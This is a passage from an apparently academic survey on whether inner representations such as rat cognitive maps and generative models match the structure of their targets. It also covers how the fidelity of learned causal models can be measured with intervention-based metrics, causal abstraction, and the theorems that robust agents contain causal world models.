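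Artiga applies a test that Shea and others have suggested. If strengthening the match between two relations makes the system more successful, and weakening it makes the system less successful, that is evidence that the system uses the match. Crickets have cells that detect the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell fires 50 times faster when there is ultrasound than when there isn't, and someone injects a substance that makes it fire 100 times faster. The relation between the cell's two states would change, but the cricket would still escape just as often, as long as each state occurred at the right time. The cricket therefore uses the two states but not the relation between them.

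Research on how animals see objects offers a possible example of a relation that a brain does use. When a monkey looks at a yellow circle and a green square, different cells respond to the colours and the shapes. According to one hypothesis, the cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in synchrony because those properties belong to the same object, and other neurons detect this timing. The relation "fires in synchrony with" would then match the relation "belongs to the same object as".

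Artiga makes the same demand of the networks that Paul Churchland and others describe. The networks' inner spaces match the structure of a domain, but someone still has to show that a network would do worse at its task if the relations among its states matched that structure less closely while each state still corresponded to the right thing.

Exploitability answers Newman's objection because none of a system's mechanisms responds to an arbitrary list of pairs. It also answers Goodman's, because the system's own processing determines the respects in which to compare the representation with the world. If the rat's brain responds to which cells fire together and not to where they are, an investigator should compare the pattern of joint firing with the maze.

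It can answer Miller's argument too. Suppose a bird has one cell for heat that makes it look for shade, one for rain that makes it look for shelter, and one for wind that makes it grip its branch. On a hot, rainy and windy day, a bird whose cells matched theory A would make one mistake, staying in the sun, while a bird whose cells matched theory B would make three. Theory B would do better only for an animal whose behaviour depended on whether heat and rain went together, and whether an animal is like this is a fact about its brain and way of life.

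But a single state can have several uses. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, point out that one brain area may classify a pattern of activity in the visual cortex by shape while another classifies the same pattern by motion. On their definition, two such classifications match to the extent that items of one type in the first fall under the corresponding type in the second. The pattern could match the shapes in a scene closely and the motions poorly, so it would have a separate degree of fidelity for each use.

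Philosophers also disagree about what counts as use. Bees that learn to associate yellow with nectar do better if the connection lasts. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink, so that the local bees learn to look for pink. Once the paint is gone, these bees find less food than bees that learned about yellow among sunflowers. Bees therefore pass Artiga's test. But they probably fail Shea's stricter condition, which would require them to have a component that detects how strong the learned connection is.

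### Does better fit cause success?

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski make the idea of use more exact by treating the match between a rat's inner map and its maze as a cause of the rat's success. They appeal to Woodward's requirement that causes have systematic effects that remain stable across a range of conditions. The brain pattern alone does not meet this requirement, because the same pattern leads to food in one maze and to a wall in another. The match does better, because improving it tends to help the rat in either maze.

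This clarifies why Newman's relation is useless. If an experimenter scrambled the joint activity of the rat's place cells, the rat would get lost, but *R* would remain the same list of pairs and would still match the maze perfectly. The rat's earlier success therefore can't have depended on that match.

An investigator can use the same approach to weigh different respects against each other. She could slightly distort the distances on the rat's map and measure how much longer the rat took to find food, then do the same with the directions. If errors in direction delayed the rat four times as much, she would have a reason to count them more heavily. She could also compare errors about rain with errors about blent days by finding out which ones led to failures.

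If the experimenter chose relations because they predicted the rat's success, it would be circular to present their predicting success as a discovery. She can avoid this by identifying the relations in some mazes and testing them in another. For example, if joint activity guided the rat in ten mazes, she could measure how well that activity matched the eleventh and predict the rat's performance before letting the rat in. Experiments on artificial networks need a similar precaution.

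### Relative to a task, but not subjective

How a representation is used determines which relations matter, but different relations can matter for different uses. Isaac mentions the map of the London Underground, which preserves the connections between stations but not the distances. The map is excellent for working out where to change trains but poor for deciding whether to walk, so how well it fits London depends on what it is used for.

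Once we specify the task and what counts as success, how well a map serves the task is a fact about the map and its target. A judgement is subjective if its truth depends on what someone thinks or feels, and the truth of this one does not. A passenger who was convinced that a transit map showed distances would still misjudge a walk planned from it.

Something still has to determine the task. For a paper map, its users do, and their purposes may depend on their preferences. For an animal, Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, suggest that the task can follow from what the system does or from a biological function, without an observer assigning it. In their example, a rat that has learned one maze is running through another. The new maze is the target because the rat is using its map there, so the map's accuracy depends on how closely the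 two mazes match.

Lee and Calder use this account to answer a version of Newman's objection. A rat's map has the same structure as countless other things in the universe, so structure alone can't determine what it is a map of. The rat's task makes it a map of the maze, because the rat uses it to get through the maze and not to deal with those other things.

Sometimes the task itself is unclear. A frog will snap at a dummy as well as at a fly. We could describe its task as catching flies or as catching small, dark, moving things, and its inner states would fit the second description better. Mamak and Miłkowski propose that the errors an animal can detect should limit how we describe its representations. If a frog never registers a difference between swallowing a dummy and a fly, nothing in its own processing supports the description "fly". Its function might still support that description,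 since frogs evolved to eat flies. If neither its processing nor its function settles which description is right, the frog's fidelity has no definite value, because its task is indefinite and not because of anyone's opinion.

Many comparisons don't depend on choosing one task. If one map of a maze is at least as good as another for every route a rat might need, it is the better map for that rat. If each map is better for some routes, neither is better overall until we decide how much each route matters.

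### Does the match do any representational work?

Even if fidelity is objective, it might not be what makes an inner state a representation. The philosopher William Ramsey has challenged anyone who talks about inner representations to explain what a state must do to function as one. Facchin illustrates the difficulty with the firing pin of a gun. When the pin touches the bullet, someone has probably pulled the trigger, and designers put the pin there because of this connection. But the pin only passes on an effect, and nobody thinks it represents the trigger.

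Facchin argued in 2021 that structural representations are no better off, because some mere detectors meet all four conditions that Gładziejewski had proposed. These conditions are that the state shares a structure with its target, that this match guides action, that the state can be used without current causal contact with the target, and that the system can detect its errors. Facchin's argument about the second condition is the most relevant here, because that condition is about use.

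The match in structure concerns the order of a detector's states in time. Suppose the temperature in a room is 15 °C at seven, 18 °C at eight and 21 °C at nine. A thermostat's strip must go through the three corresponding shapes in the same order and at the same intervals. If it took the shape for 21 °C at eight, the furnace would respond to the wrong temperature. Facchin concluded that every working detector relies on at least this match.

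However, the shapes are in the right order only because each one occurs at the right moment. No part of the thermostat measures the time between one shape and the next. Artiga's test on crickets can't be applied here, because nobody could disturb the timing while keeping every shape correct at every moment. So there is no evidence that the timing relation between shapes does anything beyond what the individual shapes do. An animal that measured the interval between two signals would be a different case.

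Lee and Calder accept Facchin's counterexamples for the sake of argument and consider several replies. Defenders could look for a fifth condition, but nobody has a good candidate. They could describe the existing conditions in more detail, since a match in timing is much weaker than the match that lets a rat compare routes before it moves. They could treat the difference as one of degree, or accept that a few unusually complex detectors are representations. This last reply is easier to accept than it sounds, because a single neuron that merely fires in response to a stimulus would still fail the conditions.

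Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto accept that structural similarity helps a system succeed, but they deny that it gives the system's states any content. They argue that people can make true or false statements about a similarity between two things, but it doesn't follow that one of the things is itself true or false of the other. Lee and Calder reply that calling a rat's map accurate or inaccurate captures how the rat's success depends on the match between the map and its surroundings. They are willing to call the rat's version "schmontent" if critics want to reserve "content" for people and their public symbols, since the explanation of the rat's behaviour would be the same.

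Matej Kohár argued in 2023 that even this explanation doesn't need the similarity, because the structure of the inner state is enough to explain success. Mamak and Miłkowski reply that similarity is a relation between two things, so it can't depend on only one of them. This is correct, but Kohár could instead claim that the brain's structure and the maze's structure together explain everything, without mentioning similarity. That might be true for a single rat in a single maze, but we would then need a separate explanation for every combination of brain and maze, and we would miss what the successful ones have in common. Mamak and Miłkowski themselves think similarity is only part of the explanation, and that a system must also compare several sources of information so it can detect when one of them is wrong.

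*Neural Representations Unobserved* objects on empirical grounds instead, arguing that neuroscientists have not observed structural representations in single neurons, in maps laid out in brain tissue or in spaces of activity. It assumes a demanding account, on which a single inner vehicle must match its target part by part, and one relation among the vehicle's parts must correspond to one relation among the target's parts. Churchland's maps consist of relations among many possible patterns of activity, so they may not meet this condition even if those relations match the world closely.

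Artiga thinks that critics such as Facchin have relied on a weak definition of structural representation, but he isn't convinced that stricter definitions help its defenders. In a broad sense, a cricket's detector also relies on a match in structure, and few people would call it a clear case of representation. The rat's map seems to be a clear case because the rat can use it to plan a route before setting off. The match may therefore not be what makes the map a representation. But Artiga doesn't deny that the match can cause the rat's success, so the fit between map and maze could still explain why one rat finds the food sooner than another.

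## What fidelity to causal structure requires

Causal relations have a direction, unlike distances in a maze, which are the same both ways and which a rat's map can match without representing direction. A system can get the direction of a causal relation wrong and still make only correct forecasts. To be faithful to causal structure, an internal model must therefore also give the right answers about interventions, and a measure of causal fidelity has to score those answers.

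### Perfect forecasts from a wrong graph

Suppose the air pressure (*P*) is low on half of all days. On low-pressure days, a barometer (*B*) reads low with probability 0.9 and a storm (*S*) arrives with probability 0.8. On high-pressure days, both probabilities are 0.1. The reading and the storm have no other connection, so the true graph is

*B* ← *P* → *S*.

A learner studies years of weather records and adopts a different graph:

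*B* → *P* → *S*.

In the model, a falling barometer lowers the pressure, which then brings a storm. A low reading has probability 0.5. Low pressure has probability 0.9 after a low reading and 0.1 after a high one, and the storm probabilities for each pressure are the true ones.

This learner forecasts perfectly. A day with low pressure, a low reading and a storm really has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. The learner multiplies the probability of a low reading by that of low pressure given the reading and that of a storm given low pressure, which is also 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8. The same agreement holds for the other seven combinations, because

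*P(pressure)* × *P(reading | pressure)* = *P(reading)* × *P(pressure | reading)*.

Both sides equal the probability that the pressure and the reading occur together, so no record of ordinary days, however long, could favour one graph over the other.

Taeb, Guo and Henckel (2025), in *Model-oriented graph distances via partially ordered sets*, state the general rule. Two graphs imply the same independences among their variables if they connect the same pairs, whichever way the arrows point, and have the same *v-structures*, where arrows from two unconnected variables meet at a third. Neither weather graph has a v-structure, but *B* → *P* ← *S* does. It implies that low readings and storms occur independently, which the records would soon show to be false.

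Now suppose someone tapes the needle to "low". The tape doesn't change the pressure, so the true probability of a storm is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

In the learner's graph nothing causes the reading, so the learner treats a forced reading like any other. It expects low pressure with probability 0.9 and a storm with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

### Counting wrong arrows and wrong predictions

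The simplest way to score the learner's graph is to count its mistakes. The *structural Hamming distance* between two graphs is the number of pairs of variables whose arrow is missing, extra or reversed in one graph compared with the other. The learner's only mistake is reversing the arrow between pressure and reading, so its graph is at distance 1 from the true one.

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, object that this count doesn't reflect how well a graph predicts interventions. Their *structural intervention distance* is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which the graph can give a wrong prediction about the second variable when someone sets the first. Three variables make six such pairs:

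| What someone forces | What the learner predicts | True probability | Learner's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | Low reading | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Low pressure | Storm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Low reading | Low pressure | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Low reading | Storm | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Storm | Low pressure | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Storm | Low reading | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The learner's model is wrong about three of the six possible effects of one variable on another. Because one arrow is reversed, the model implies that pressure has no effect on the barometer and that the barometer affects both the pressure and the storm.

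To compute such predictions, Peters and Bühlmann combine the learner's graph with the observed probabilities. If the graph shows *Y* as a direct cause of *X*, setting *X* leaves *Y* at its ordinary probability. Otherwise,

*P(y | do(x))* = Σ *P(y | x, z)* × *P(z)*,

where the sum runs over the possible values *z* of the direct causes of *X* in the learner's graph. For the true graph, this means averaging over high and low pressure when someone sets the needle.

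A different learner might have the true graph plus a needless arrow from *B* to *S*. Its structural Hamming distance is also 1, but its structural intervention distance is 0. When someone tapes the needle, this learner correctly averages over the pressure. In its records, the reading makes no difference to storms once the pressure is known, so the extra arrow has zero effect and the learner predicts 0.45.

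Peters and Bühlmann prove that the structural intervention distance is zero exactly when the learner's graph contains every true arrow, however many needless ones it also has. They accept that needless arrows make estimation harder. The learner with the extra arrow has to estimate how often storms follow a low reading when pressure is high, which happens on only 5 per cent of days. A thousand days of records would contain about 50 examples, so the learner could easily estimate a small false effect for the arrow by chance.

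The measure also depends on a convention about how someone uses a graph. If a graph of the weather has no arrows, its user has no causes to average over in the formula above, so she treats every correlation as an effect. She predicts 0.73 for the taped needle and is wrong about four of the six pairs. If she instead took the missing arrows to mean that nothing affects anything, she would be wrong only about the two effects of pressure.

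In longer chains, a learner can forecast well even when its causal graph is badly wrong. Suppose low pressure brings storms and storms bring floods, so the true graph is *P* → *S* → *F*. A learner with the reversed chain, *F* → *S* → *P*, could fit every observation. Yet Peters and Bühlmann show that reversing a chain gives the largest possible structural intervention distance, which is 6 out of 6 here.

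In one simulation study, pairs of random graphs that differed by only one or two arrows had very different structural intervention distances. Among the methods compared for inferring graphs from data, the standard PC algorithm got the fewest arrows wrong with 40 variables and 100 data points, but it made the most mistakes about interventions. The algorithm returns a set of graphs that it can't distinguish using observational data. With five variables and 100 data points, the worst graph in that set predicted the effects of interventions worse than a random graph did in 77 of 100 trials.

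Taeb and colleagues point out that the structural intervention distance isn't a distance in the mathematical sense. It can be zero for two different graphs, and it can change when the learner's graph and the true one are swapped. They propose instead to count the fewest steps needed to get from one model to another, where each step leads to a neighbouring model. For causal graphs like those of the weather, this is a version of the Hamming distance. Adding or removing an arrow takes one step and reversing one takes two, so the learner with the reversed arrow would score 2 and the learner with the extra arrow 1. This ranks the two learners sensibly but doesn't show which predictions are wrong.

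### Averaging the error over interventions

Neither count reflects the size of a mistake. The structural intervention distance would have counted a predicted storm probability of 0.46 as a full error when the truth was 0.45, just as it does for 0.73. Neither count depends on the equations behind the arrows either, so a learner with the true graph would have no errors even if it estimated that low pressure brings a storm with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8.

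A third measure is the average error over interventional distributions:

error = Σ *w*ᵢ × *d*(*p*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ).

Here *i* runs over the interventions, *p*ᵢ is the true distribution after intervention *i*, *q*ᵢ is the learner's prediction, *d* is some measure of the gap between them, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1.

Let *d* be the error in the predicted probability of a storm, and consider forcing either the pressure or the barometer low or high. The learner with the reversed arrow makes no error when someone sets the pressure. When someone sets the barometer, it predicts 0.73 or 0.17, but the true probability is 0.45 both times, so it is off by 0.28. The learner that has the true graph but underestimates the effect of low pressure is off by 0.2 when someone forces the pressure low and by 0 when someone forces it high. When someone sets the barometer, it predicts 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35,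 which is off by 0.1.

| Weights | Error with reversed arrow | Error with true graph, wrong strength |
|---|---|---|
| All on setting the pressure | 0 | 0.10 |
| All on setting the barometer | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Equal for all four interventions | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The learner with the wrong strength forecasts worse on ordinary days but is better at predicting what happens when someone moves the needle. Which learner is more faithful therefore depends on how much weight each kind of prediction gets.

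The weights have to specify how much each intervention matters, and an intervention includes the value a variable is set to. If *d* covers several outcomes, each outcome needs a weight too. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) leaves these choices to the model's user. In its example, one researcher doesn't care whether a model predicts people's gender correctly and gives that variable a weight of zero, while another cares about gender but not height.

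An animal's or machine's task could determine how much weight each intervention gets, as it could for errors of distance and direction on a rat's map. A sailor who reads a barometer but never touches it loses nothing if their model reverses the arrow between air pressure and the barometer. But it would be odd for a general measure of how well a model matches causal structure to ignore an intervention just because nobody performs it. Weighting all interventions equally makes the result depend on how finely they are divided. If the barometer had ten settings and the pressure only two, the barometer would count five times as much.

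Beckers and colleagues often use the largest error instead of the average. This avoids weighting the interventions, but someone still has to choose which ones to include. For storms, the largest error is 0.28 with the reversed arrow and 0.2 with the wrong strength. They also define a measure for when small errors are acceptable, based on the probability that the error exceeds a threshold.

They add that some models make different predictions only when someone intervenes on several variables together. For example, a staircase lamp may have one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, setting just one leaves the lamp with an even chance of being on. A model in which the lamp comes on at random would predict this correctly, and only setting both switches would show that it is wrong.

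Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, however. If each prediction is about how setting some of the variables affects one other variable, Peters and Bühlmann calculate that *p* variables give *p*(2^(*p*−1) − 1) predictions to check. That is 9 for three variables and more than ten million for twenty, without counting the different values each variable could be set to.

### How a coarse model can be faithful

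A model can leave out detail and still be right about all the interventions it describes. If fidelity required a variable for every molecule of air, no usable model would qualify, because no brain or network could represent them all.

Suppose a room has two identical heaters, and its average temperature depends only on how much heat they produce together. A coarse model replaces the two heaters with a single variable, total power. Someone who wants to know what happens when the left heater comes on can reason in two ways:

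1. Intervene, then coarsen. Work out how the air in each part of the room warms up, and then take the average, which might be 18 °C.
2. Coarsen, then intervene. Describe the action as raising total power by one kilowatt, and use the coarse model to predict the average temperature.

If the two routes always lead to the same answer, the coarse model is a faithful *causal abstraction* of the detailed one. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, made this condition precise. They call the coarse model an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention *i*,

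τ(*P*^do(*i*)) = *Q*^do(ω(*i*)).

*P*^do(*i*) is the detailed model's distribution after the intervention, τ is the rule that turns detailed states into coarse ones, ω(*i*) is the coarse version of the intervention, and *Q* is the coarse model's distribution. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) states the condition as a requirement that interventions and transformations commute, meaning their order makes no difference.

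Some coarse variables can't meet this condition. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. Some trials of diets that raised total cholesterol found less heart disease, while others found more. The accepted explanation is that LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it.

Suppose a patient has an LDL level of 120, an HDL level of 50 and a 10 per cent risk of heart disease. One diet raises her LDL to 140 and her risk to 12 per cent. Another raises her HDL to 70 and lowers her risk to 8 per cent. Both diets raise her total cholesterol from 170 to 190. A model that contains only the total has to predict the same risk for both diets, so it must be wrong about at least one. A more careful estimate wouldn't help, because the total combines LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on risk.

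Beckers and colleagues measure how far an abstraction is from exact by the largest mismatch between the two routes over all allowed interventions and background conditions. An exact abstraction has a mismatch of zero. If one of the two heaters stood beside a draughty window, it might warm the room to 17.6 °C while the other warmed it to 18 °C. A coarse model that predicted 17.8 °C for either heater would be off by at most 0.2 degrees. For the patient's two diets, the best available prediction, 10 per cent, is off by 2 percentage points in each case.

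The largest gap can be too strict a measure of error. Beckers and colleagues point out that someone could in principle bring a room to an average of 70 °F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. People who set a thermostat don't mean that, and a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do it. Beckers and colleagues therefore allow an *intervention distribution*, which gives the probability of each detailed way to carry out a coarse intervention. If nine out of ten patients who raised their total cholesterol did so through LDL, a model that predicted a risk of 12 per cent would be exactly right for nine and 4 percentage points too high for one, an average error of only 0.4 points. But the average error would be much larger if a new diet that raised HDL became popular, even though neither the model nor the biology had changed.

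Scientific models usually match causal structure only approximately. Beckers and colleagues discuss a study that grouped detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific into a few broad states, one of which corresponded to El Niño. The resulting model predicted how the wind states would affect the temperature states, though not perfectly. The ideal gas law is also only approximately true of real gases. It leaves some interventions undefined, since it isn't clear what it would mean to change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume fixed. For this reason, Rubenstein and colleagues and Beckers and colleagues both specify which interventions a model is supposed to cover.

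A small error in a detailed model can be serious when its states are grouped into coarser ones. Suppose "low pressure" means anything below 1,010 hectopascals. A model that predicts 1,009 when the truth is 1,011 is off by only 2 hectopascals but gets the coarse state wrong, while a model that predicts 1,050 when the truth is 1,030 is off by 20 but gets it right. Evaluators therefore have to choose the level of description before measuring the fit.

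For a learned inner model, the detailed system is the part of the world that the learner represents. The learner can group many states of the air as "low pressure" without losing causal fidelity, as long as those states have the same effects on the things it represents. But a model in which the needle causes the pressure is still wrong at this coarser level, because taping the needle at a low reading doesn't change the pressure, yet the learner predicts that the pressure will probably be low. Researchers apply the same condition inside artificial networks, with a network's activity as the detailed system and a causal model as the coarse one.

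### Generative models as causal maps

Many philosophers and neuroscientists think brains contain models of the causes of their sensory signals. According to the theory of *predictive coding*, a brain uses a *generative model* to predict the signals that various causes would produce. It compares these predictions with the signals it receives and changes its hypothesis about the cause to reduce the difference, called *prediction error*. If an animal is looking at a tiger, for example, the hypothesis "tiger" should on average leave smaller errors than the hypothesis "plush toy". The animal can also reduce the error by acting to make the signals fit its predictions.

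In *Predictive coding and representationalism*, Gładziejewski (2015) argues that a generative model works like a map and meets his four conditions for a structural representation. He argues that the model shares structure with the world in its hidden variables, the relations among its variables, and its prior probabilities.

The weather gives an example of each. Pressure is a hidden variable for someone who can't feel it and has to infer it from a barometer. The relations include how strongly pressure affects the reading and the storm. The prior probability is how likely low pressure is before she looks at the barometer. With a prior of 0.5, a low reading raises the probability of low pressure to 0.9. In a drier region where the pressure is low on only a fifth of days, it should raise it only to

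(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

A traveller who kept her old prior would therefore expect too many storms there, even if her causal graph was perfect.

But a model can match the world in most of these respects and still have the wrong causal structure. The learner with the reversed arrow has a variable for pressure, gives low pressure the right overall probability of 0.5, and has the right strengths for the statistical relations among its variables. It only gets the direction of one relation wrong. Finding the right hidden variables and probabilities in a brain would therefore be good evidence of a statistical match, but would not show whether the causal structure also matched.

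A brain that uses predictive coding could still make this error. A defender of the theory could point out that generative models run from hidden causes to sensory signals, so a brain could hardly treat the light that reaches its eyes as a cause of the weather. But this protects only the step from the world to the senses. The needle's position is a hidden cause of what a person sees, and the storm is a hidden cause of what she hears. Both are out in the world, as is the pressure, and the brain could get the causal arrows among the three wrong.

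Defenders of generative models often mention causal and statistical structure together. *Moderate Predictive Processing* quotes Andy Clark as saying that the model is meant to capture the statistical structure of its inputs by tracking "the causal matrix responsible for that very structure". Williams (2018), in *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, likewise holds that mental models share a network of causal and statistical relations with the world. He argues that our psychological abilities depend on prediction, and that successful prediction depends on how accurately our models capture this "causal-statistical structure". His argument works for predicting what will happen if someone moves the needle, but predictions on ordinary days, when no one moves it, depend only on the statistical part.

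The difference matters as soon as the system acts. Suppose the learner with the reversed arrow wants to avoid a storm. It could push the needle up to "high", expecting the probability of a storm to fall to 0.17, but the probability would still be 0.45.

Yu and Inamura (2026), in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, raise a similar concern about *world models*, the networks some robots use to predict the results of their actions. They argue that most of these networks learn how likely each next state is given the current state and the observed action, which may differ from how likely it is when someone sets the action from outside. For example, villagers might bring in their laundry when their barometer falls, so storms often follow. If recordings of the village leave out the barometer, a network trained on them could learn to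 expect a storm whenever a robot brings in the laundry. Yu and Inamura propose a framework for learning causal models through interaction, but their paper is conceptual and doesn't test the framework.

In *Are generative models structural representations?*, Facchin rejects Gładziejewski's argument on other grounds, and he thinks its flaws can't easily be repaired. He insists that the similarity has to hold between the target and the vehicle, a concrete state of the brain. This matters because scientists often draw a generative model as a graph, and the graph may share the world's structure even if the brain states it describes aren't related in the same way. To show that a brain has a causal map, an investigator would need to find which relations among its states correspond to the graph's arrows.

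### Can a divergence detect the barometer error?

Kiefer and Hohwy (2018), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, also defend the view that generative models represent by structural resemblance. They think this view has more in common with theories that explain a state's content by its role in the system than with theories that explain it by its causes. They measure misrepresentation with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

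*D(p ‖ q)* = Σ *p(x)* × ln(*p(x)* / *q(x)*).

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Kiefer and Hohwy apply it to two distributions inside the system. Working out exactly what a generative model implies about hidden causes is often too difficult, so the brain is supposed to use a quicker approximation. The divergence measures the gap between this approximation and what the model really implies. Suppose the learner sees a low reading. Its model implies that the pressure is low with probability 0.9, but its quick estimate is 0.7. The divergence of the estimate from the model is then

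0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.1) ≈ 0.15.

An advantage of this measure is that the system can in principle reduce the gap without knowing the truth about the world. For the same reason, the measure can't detect a mistake in the model itself. If someone tapes the needle to "low" and the learner's quick estimate is 0.9, the divergence is zero because the estimate matches the model, even though the true probability of low pressure is 0.5.

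Comparing the learner's distribution over ordinary days with the true one wouldn't help an outside investigator either. The learner gives all eight combinations of pressure, reading and storm their correct probabilities, so the two distributions are identical. Every ratio in the formula is therefore 1 and every logarithm is 0, and no other way of comparing the distributions would do better.

This result depends on what else the investigator knows. Peters and Bühlmann ran simulations in which every variable was a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise, with the same noise variance for every variable. Under those assumptions, observations are enough to identify the true graph. A learner restricted to them couldn't reverse an arrow and still fit the data, so a divergence over observations could detect the error. It can't do so in the barometer example, because the reversed graph fits perfectly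 with probabilities as simple as the true ones.

The divergence does detect the error if the investigator compares distributions after an intervention. With the needle taped to "low", the true and predicted probabilities of a storm are 0.45 and 0.73, and the divergence is

0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.73) + 0.55 × ln(0.55 / 0.27) ≈ 0.17.

Kiefer and Hohwy also discuss objective misrepresentation, which is a failure to correspond with the facts. If the needle is taped to "low" while the pressure is high, the learner's confidence that the pressure is low would count as misrepresentation in this sense. But the barometer is also wrong on a tenth of ordinary days, and on those days someone with the true graph would be wrong along with the learner who has the arrow reversed. To tell the two apart, the investigator has to include days on which someone has moved the needle. If she includes only one such day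 in a hundred, the average divergence in the storm forecasts falls to about 0.002, although the learner is as wrong about the barometer as before.

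## Whether successful learning produces causal fidelity

The learner that reversed the arrow between air pressure and barometer was wrong only about interventions. This suggests that a system that copes with many kinds of change has probably got the causes right, because most causal mistakes would have made it fail at some of them. The main objection, which comes from evolution, is that a system can succeed with any inner states that are useful to it, and useful states may match the world poorly.

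### From good regulators to adaptable agents

An earlier version of the argument appears in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, which the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the 1970 paper's theorem proves much less than its title suggests. The theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps the outcome as predictable as possible responds to each state of the system in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby counted this list of responses as a model, even though the response could be the same in every state. For example, if a greenhouse does best with its window always shut, a strip of tape that keeps the window shut is a good regulator without modeling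 anything.

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a stronger result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Any agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. For example, suppose a doctor moves to a ward where patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting first, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

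The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a grower decides each evening whether to cover her trees. Covered trees are worth 6 to her whatever the weather. Uncovered trees are worth 10 if there is no frost and 0 if there is. An investigator knows these values and wants to find out how likely frost would be if someone removed the hedge around the orchard. The true probability, *p*, is 0.7.

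If someone removes the hedge, uncovered trees are worth only 10 × 0.3 = 3 on average, so the grower covers them. This decision shows only that *p* is above 0.4. To find the exact figure, the investigator tells her that someone will remove the hedge with probability *q* and will otherwise heat the orchard so that no frost can form. Uncovered trees are now worth

10 × (1 − *qp*),

which equals 6 when *qp* = 0.4. The investigator raises *q* from zero and sees the grower start covering her trees at *q* ≈ 0.57, so *p* = 0.4 / 0.57 ≈ 0.7.

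The investigator can then repeat this with the hedge in place. If the probability of frost differs, the hedge affects frost. Richens and Everitt work backwards from the variables that directly affect the payoff to recover the causal graph of everything that influences the payoff, along with the graph's probabilities.

### Approximate success and approximate models

No real agent always makes the best decision. *Regret* is the difference in average value between the best decision and the one the agent makes. If the grower's regret can be as large as 0.5, she might switch anywhere between *q* = 0.50 and *q* = 0.64, and the investigator's estimate of *p* could be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.80. If her regret is never more than 0.05, a tenth as much, the estimate must lie between 0.69 and 0.71, a range about a tenth as wide.

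Richens and Everitt prove that this holds in general. When regret is small, the largest error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove a converse, that an agent whose causal model has small errors can make decisions with regret that grows in proportion to those errors.

An agent with some regret may also miss weak causes. Suppose the probability of frost is 0.65 with the hedge and 0.7 without it. If the grower's regret can reach 0.5, the estimate with the hedge could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.74. This overlaps with the range without the hedge, so her decisions may not show that the hedge matters. With a regret of at most 0.05, the two ranges no longer overlap. Under the theorem, then, the better an agent copes with change, the more accurate its causal model must be, and the weaker the causes the model must include.

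The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff, just as covering trees doesn't change the weather. This rules out most tasks in which an agent acts on its surroundings, but *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, according to its title, reaches the same conclusion "even under mediation", that is, for tasks where decisions do affect those variables. The best decision must also depend on the environment, because if a grower should always cover her trees, her decisions would reveal nothing about it. The theorem also has exceptions for finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how much the payoff fluctuates but not its average.

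The most demanding condition is that the agent must do well after every mixture of *local interventions*. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables. No grower has coped with every combination of hedges, heaters and artificial frosts. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned less complete causal models, but they don't prove how much such agents must know.

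The theorem's conclusion goes beyond its assumption, although one might object that doing well after every intervention is nearly the same as knowing what every intervention does. An investigator who observes only the agent's decisions can work out from them how variables that the agent may never observe affect one another.

### Reaching many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that pursues many goals in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, an agent with a failure rate of δ is at least 1 − δ times as likely to succeed as the best possible agent.

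The proof recovers a model from the agent's choices. Suppose a worn button opens a door with probability 0.7. The investigator tells a robot to press it ten times and lets it choose whether success will mean the door opening at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The best choice is "more than *r*" when *r* is 6 or less and "at most *r*" when *r* is 7 or more, because 7 is the median number of openings. The investigator can see where the robot switches as *r* increases and infer that the probability is around 0.7. More presses give a finer estimate.

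If *P* is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the worn button, the bound works out as follows:

| Longest goals (*n*) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

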